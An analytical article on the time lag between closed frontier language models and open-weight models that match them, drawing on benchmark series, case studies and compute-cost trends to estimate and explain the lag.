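Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then its rivals work out what it did, partly by reverse engineering and distillation, and catch up. The article divides the history of language models into three such cycles and claims that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one.

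| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 16–17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The article sometimes treats GPT-4 as the starting model of the first era, but this hardly affects the time because OpenAI released both models in March 2023.

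Three catch-up times are weak evidence of a trend, since three unrelated times would be in falling order one time in six. The halving also depends on which models start each era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 to start the agent era because it was reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. If GPT-5.2 starts the agent era and the full o1 starts the reasoning era, both catch-up times are about six months, and the second halving disappears.

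The first era's end date is also debatable. Mixtral 8x22B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on three of the era's four benchmarks in Meta's tests, which suggests that an open model had caught up by April 2024, after about 13 months. The article's standard for catching up is inconsistent too. It counts DeepSeek-V3 as a match for GPT-4o with a score of 94.1 against 95.5, but it required R1-0528 to equal o1-preview.

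Part of the apparent acceleration comes from smaller starting gaps. Llama 2, the first open model near the frontier, was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models took another 12 months to close the gap. R1 was 12.1 points behind, and R1-0528 closed that gap about four months later. Open models gained about three points a month in both cases, so these figures are not evidence that followers worked faster. The two gaps were measured on different tests, however, so the points are not strictly comparable.

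Other benchmarks give different trends. On the index Raschka used, R1 took 130 days, slightly less than the 4.8 months for agents. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* finds that the lag fell steeply in coding, but that the average across all its benchmarks stayed almost flat.

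A model that clearly beats another on a benchmark may still be less useful in practice. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the composite, but Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, which they attribute to Anthropic's better products. They also warn that developers can raise scores on public benchmarks by building RL environments that closely imitate the tests. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis described Opus as its main coding model for the six months after Opus 4.5 came out, although Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on the composite during that time.

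Catch-up times seem to have fallen from well over a year for GPT-4 to around half a year or less since 2025. The evidence that they halved repeatedly is much weaker, and so is any forecast that extends that pattern to the next era.

### The cases side by side

| Frontier result | Follower | Time | What the follower achieved | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | 7 months | A better model, which DeepMind withheld | Knowing that scale would pay off |
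| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | Near-equal scores, with weights on request | Compute, then expertise |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | About 7 months | Close, but not equal | Unpublished details and chip memory |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | An open-weight match | Compute for a much larger base model |
| o1-preview | R1 | 130 days | An open-weight match on a broad index | Finding a training method that worked |
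| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | A match on four agent benchmarks | Probably practice tasks and scoring |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | A match on the same benchmarks | Probably the same |

The two slowest efforts to catch up were both Meta's, and each time it had to pay for a training run at a new scale. DeepMind, Baker's laboratory and DeepSeek already had most of the resources they needed and mainly had to learn what worked. A general speedup over time doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gopher and RoseTTAFold are among the oldest cases and took only seven months. A future result that depends on a much larger base model would therefore probably take longer to match than o1 did.

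This pattern rests on a handful of famous cases, and identifying the obstacles is partly a matter of judgement. The cases also exclude any result that nobody has matched yet, so reproducing a result could take longer than the 23 months it took for GPT-3.

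## What benchmarks show about the lag

Case studies give the lag for one famous result at a time. Several organisations measure it more systematically by comparing open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they calculate the lag.

### How scores become months

To measure the lag on a single benchmark, an analyst can set score thresholds, say at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it.

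Estimates of the lag can differ widely for the same release, because a model that finally matches an old closed model may also be nearly as good as much newer ones. Llama 3.1 405B reached the level of GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4 came out. On the index that Raschka used, it was only 71 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so by that measure there was no lag for about seven weeks.

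Thresholds on one benchmark stop being useful once most models score close to 100%, which is one reason why Cloutier and colleagues use different tests for each era. An index avoids the problem by putting many tests on one scale. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), builds a similar scale with a formula from exam marking. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

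p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI rates models' ability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale, so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It fitted these ratings to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled them so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These ratings imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

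An analyst can convert a rating into a lag by looking up when a closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Raschka's index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368, during that time. The release widened the gap in points but did not add to the lag, which is counted from the date a closed model first reached 337.

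The lag averaged over every day is therefore longer than the lag on release days. For K3.1 Pro, the average over those 29 days would be about 79 days.

### The main series

Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from October 2025, covered models released since January 2023. For each score on the index, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average was 3.5 months, reported in the headline as three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted a statistical tie as catching up, so it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4, which scored 126.

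In May 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculated the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and refitted the index each time. It considered the closed model clearly better only if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher.

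The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025, so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. But its confidence interval ran from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of closed models released that same month.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the gap was smallest around R1's release used thresholds instead, with about 110 data points. It separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

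CAISI's tests also show fairly long lags. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, which Zhipu released on 16 June, at the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, but both of these Chinese models were open-weight.

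Three further estimates cover cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months, with GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete attacks on its own. They found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks.

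The last two estimates may describe the same gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count Epoch's six to seven months back from October to March or April, and Mythos Preview came out in April. Anthropic published its comparison on 29 September, when slightly less time had passed since that release. Anthropic's comparison is less reliable because two models can both build complete attacks without being equally good at it, and because Anthropic competes with Zhipu.

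| Series | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ECI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI's ECI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
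| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, broad index | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, broad index | 175 days at release |

*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Mozilla estimate that matches Epoch's four months.

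The overall lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December at a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals had kept their weights private, Raschka's lag in early December would have been about six months instead of three.

### One model, several lags

Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026, and estimates of the lag based on it differed widely within a few weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3 also finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking.

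Other testers found K3 well behind.

| Measure | K3's result | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding test | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Raschka's broad index | A level closed models reached in late April | 95 days |
| CyScenarioBench, long cyberattack tasks | First solves, which closed models achieved in early 2026 | Roughly 4–6 months |
| The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best closed models | Clearly behind, but hard to date |

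Raschka counts the 95 days to the publication of the weights, which Moonshot had scheduled for 27 July. The lag would be 84 days if counted to the day Moonshot presented the model.

At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3's first solves came only a few months after those of closed models. Irregular suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

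K3 compares less well with closed models on the network attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven. K3 had caught up if the lag is measured by when an open-weight model first completed the attack, but not if the model has to succeed reliably. The same testers also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The testers' estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is very uncertain because it is based on this benchmark alone.

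In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged the model to be at least four months behind the frontier overall, and probably six. He thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. He also noted that all of K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tasks. K3 would probably look weaker in a comparison at equal effort.

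### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. By the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months before it. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing the results, found a lag of eight months. On coding, Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI's overall comparison found a lag of six months for GLM-5.2.

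Developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models also train more aggressively towards public benchmarks, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's software tests seem to fit this explanation. They include SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and PortBench, a set of tasks CAISI has not published, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

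| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern, beating GPT-5.5 on the public test but falling 17 points behind it on PortBench. PortBench may test something that GPT-5.5 does unusually well, so a low score there does not prove that a developer trained towards the public test. The 17-benchmark analysis is stronger evidence of such training because the gap between public and private results appears across many tests.

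Part of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, but these companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score. Closed developers have also had more chance to see some of the supposedly private material, which could raise their models' scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers of closed models have to send their questions to the developers' servers.

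Bad hosting cannot easily explain CAISI's results, though. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce the developers' published scores on a science test. It also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu recommends, so a small set-up mistake can noticeably change a comparison.

The measured lag also depends on which models have benchmark scores. When Epoch AI published its October 2025 estimate, it did not yet have enough scores for some recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and warned that this made the current gap look larger than it was. Missing data can also make the gap look too small, since none of these series can fully account for closed models that developers have finished but not released.

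The measured lag varies more across narrow tests than across broad ones. K3 led in front-end coding but trailed badly in simulated attacks, and a broad index averages out such differences. A broad index is therefore a better guide to the general state of competition, but a narrow test is more useful to a government worried about one dangerous ability, provided the tasks resemble real use.

### Has the lag grown or shrunk since R1?

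Epoch's two estimates of the lag, three months and then four, are weak evidence that it changed. Epoch used a different method for each, the first is an average over nearly three years while the second covers five months, and four months lies inside the first estimate's confidence interval.

The 17-benchmark analysis, which applies one method throughout, gives better evidence that the lag grew after R1 came out. Public and private benchmarks show the same trend, although they have no tests in common. The analysis cautions that some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves. It also ends before Moonshot released K3.

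Open-weight models have caught up more quickly since R1, at least on Raschka's index. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The last figure is close to the 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so it isn't a clear new low.

AISI also found a shorter lag in cybersecurity. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. A test that Epoch AI published in October gives a partial answer. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions that had not yet received them, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

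The lag most likely grew during 2025 and early 2026, then shrank again from the summer of 2026. On broad public tests, it is now probably somewhat shorter than when R1 came out. This is less clear on private tests of general ability, because the longest series of those results stops before the releases that narrowed the gap elsewhere.

A lag of a given length also represents more progress than it used to. K3's lag was fewer months than before, thezvi remarked, "but the months are denser now". The ECI gives a rough measure of this change. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of more than two points a month since April.

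In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on the ECI. Fable 5.1, the model that K3.1 Pro matched on Raschka's index, scores 166 on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro also matches it on the ECI, the best open-weight model is still 8 points behind the best closed one, even though the lag in months is shorter. This comparison is rough because Epoch's scores can shift as it adds data. For example, the score for OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 between the two ECI estimates.

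### Which abilities take longest to match?

Scores on school-level competition mathematics show almost no lag, but these tests have become too easy to reveal one between the leading models. On CAISI's three sets of problems, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, and GPT-5.5 between 96.4% and 100%. R1's early success in mathematics may have closed a gap that has since reopened on harder problems.

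Results in software engineering are mixed. K3 led in front-end coding, where people can judge a page at a glance. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

Lags are longer on tasks that take many steps. In AISI's tests of separate cybersecurity skills, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate skills but did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from seven months earlier.

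The research group METR measures a similar ability by estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. METR estimated 58 minutes for Moonshot's November 2025 model, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old.

Open-weight models also lag in visual and abstract reasoning. They are about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with unpublished questions, V4 Pro solved 46% in CAISI's tests, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. Reasoning has the longest lag of any category in the 17-benchmark analysis, but all three of its reasoning tests are private, so the analysis cannot show how much of the lag is due to the ability being tested and how much to the tests being private.

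The evidence for long tasks is stronger because AISI ran both kinds of cyber test itself on the same models. But it has only a few simulated networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls halfway through an attack because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. A lack of security skill would matter mostly to attackers and defenders, while trouble with long plans would slow open-weight models in almost any extended work.

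## What training costs and compute budgets imply

The long waits for open models as good as GPT-3 and GPT-4 ended when Meta paid for a training run at a new scale. If frontier training keeps getting more expensive, later results might take as long to match. But a follower can spend less than the leader did, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year. The lag depends on how fast that cost falls, how much less compute followers have, and how quickly their compute grows.

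### Two cost trends

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49% a year.

Other estimates of the rise in cost are lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, about doubling every year. He includes only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so he may be missing the most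 expensive recent runs.

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The usual estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is a reduction of about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all between threefold and fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 4- to 8-fold, depending on which family of models it uses for calibration.

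Estimates that include post-training are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the most direct measure of what a follower gains. For each score on a broad index, it finds the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the typical line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

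The individual lines in MIRI's study range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some are drawn through only two or three models. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic objected that later models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks, and noted that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use, where the method doesn't count it. The critic still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year, not far from the study's forecast of 20-fold.

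| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute and task length | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks, without distilled models | 4–8× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | 20× (2–200×) |

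These differences greatly affect a follower's costs. Suppose a frontier run costs $100 million and chips keep improving by 49% a year. Reaching the same level a year later would cost about $22 million if efficiency improves threefold, or $7 million if it improves tenfold. But chips don't always get cheaper to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that tight supply had raised the hourly price by about 30% by May 2026.

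### Efficiency helps the leader too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs need not remove the leader's advantage. They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *i* is the money invested in compute, *f_h* converts money into arithmetic operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves the first function and better algorithms improve the second.

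These improvements reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and increase the performance possible on a given budget (the performance effect). For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion and a follower $100 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The follower can now reach the leader's old level, but the leader can train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion.

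So capabilities spread while the largest investors keep finding new ones first. Pilz and colleagues identify an exception when performance has a ceiling and the leader is close to it, because further efficiency gains then help mainly the followers. School-level competition mathematics seems to have reached this point. The basic model assumes that each developer's budget stays constant and that everyone has the same algorithms. In reality, the gap is wider because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept many of their discoveries private.

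Leaders may also gain more from the same discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed without them. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and others from the literature added less than another tenfold.

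Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level, which took more compute. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as compute increases.

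The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. Followers already use Transformers, so they already have this gain. The finding matters more for future innovations. If one works best at the largest scale, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute will get less out of it, even if it learns the method immediately.

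Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a similar conclusion from data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Below the frontier, technique mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Technique therefore helps followers reach old levels more than it helps them overtake the leader. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute only from model size and the amount of training text, which leaves out reinforcement learning, so their results may describe 2026 models less well.

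### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The two Chinese companies had to publish accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain. Epoch AI divides the spending into research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, which is running finished models for customers.

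| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Scaled up to a full year, Zhipu's R&D compute alone is about an eleventh of Anthropic's, and MiniMax's is about a twentieth. This scaling is rough because both companies' spending was probably growing during the year.

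The leaders' budgets have since grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Chinese companies have much less revenue to match this spending, as the six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

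Even a Chinese company with enough money may be unable to buy the chips it needs. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to comply with the 2022 rules.

China's own chips don't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes in 2026 will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's will equal 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's and about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's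 through 2028. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Chinese laboratories can use more chips than Huawei makes, since they also own Nvidia chips, rent others through cloud services and obtain some through smuggling. Policy could also change the supply quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

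Export controls can affect the lag only through training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

### How much can a follower skip?

AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these runs from their size, chip speed and typical rental prices, then compared it with each company's total R&D compute spending. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released.

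A follower that knew exactly what worked could skip the experiments, go straight to the final run, and repeat OpenAI's results with only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. No real follower comes close to this. The share of R&D compute that goes into final runs is 2.4 times OpenAI's at MiniMax and only 1.3 times OpenAI's at Zhipu. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

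These shares don't measure the whole benefit of following. A company that knows a method can work may spend just as large a share on experiments but learn more from each one. Denain and Wu think that the three companies they studied are too few and the estimates too uncertain to show whether followers save much.

### The case that followers cannot make up a tenfold gap

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate by being more efficient. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. He argued that inventing or copying methods would not be enough.

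Scarcity can encourage invention, and DeepSeek, which has little compute, developed a useful method in GRPO. But testing an idea also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Ho points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

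Copying helps, as R1 and RoseTTAFold showed, but Ho doubts that it makes a tenfold difference. Research on other industries suggests a much smaller effect. In one study, when firms working on similar technology raised their R&D by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2–3%. The comparison is loose, because market value doesn't measure efficiency. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially laboratories that publish their methods and weights.

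Ho thinks that training on the leaders' outputs could narrow the gap severalfold, but probably not by the full tenfold. He concludes that laboratories with so little compute probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, though he stresses that the evidence is limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could change this.

This is a stronger argument against followers overtaking the leaders than against followers matching old results. If a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, the compute gap is still tenfold, but the follower can now reach last year's frontier with half the compute. Similarly, the leaders' ability to copy from followers helps them stay ahead but doesn't make their earlier results harder to match.

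### A simple model of the lag

A short calculation shows how these quantities fit together. The model is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published source.

Suppose a leader reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, when a follower can afford only *C*/*K*. What the follower learns from the leader reduces the compute it needs to *C*/*D*. Each year, the follower's compute grows by a factor *g*, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor *e*. After *t* years, the follower has *C*·*g*ᵗ/*K* and needs *C*/(*D*·*e*ᵗ). It catches up when these amounts are equal, which gives

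lag in years = ln(K/D) / (ln g + ln e).

The lag is about 11 months if the gap is tenfold (*K* = 10), compute grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4), efficiency improves threefold a year (*e* = 3) and copying saves nothing (*D* = 1). If copying saves a factor of three (*D* = 3), the lag falls to 6 months. With the same saving, a hundredfold gap gives a lag of 17 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, each tenfold increase in the gap adds about 11 months.

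The formula omits the leader's later growth because the follower is trying to reach a fixed level. But that growth matters for the next result, because a leader that grows faster than its followers will start from a larger *K*.

The values of *g* and *e* should come from evidence where possible. No good public data series tracks the growth of followers' compute, so the table below uses three stand-ins. The highest is 4, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate of OpenAI's computing power. The middle value is 2.5, the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, according to Epoch AI. The lowest is 2, close to the expected growth from 2025 to 2026 in the number of AI chips Huawei makes. The table assumes a tenfold gap and no separate saving from copying.

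| Yearly efficiency gain (*e*) | Lag if *g* = 2 | Lag if *g* = 2.5 | Lag if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, typical of pretraining estimates | 14 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10, Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 9 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 20, MIRI's forecast for catching up | 7 months | 7 months | 6 months |

Each lag would be about 30% longer for a company that starts 20 times behind, as MiniMax roughly does in R&D compute. A threefold saving from copying would cut the lags in the table nearly in half. Applying that saving to the bottom row would count some gains twice, because MIRI's estimate already includes much of what followers gain by copying and distillation. The middle row also includes some of these gains.

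### Why are the measured lags shorter?

Most measured lags for 2026 are shorter than the table suggests, including Epoch AI's four-month average from May. CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro fits the table better, as do the longer lags on private benchmarks.

According to Interconnects, Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. With *e* = 2.5 and *g* = 4, a tenfold gap should take a year to close, but K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index.

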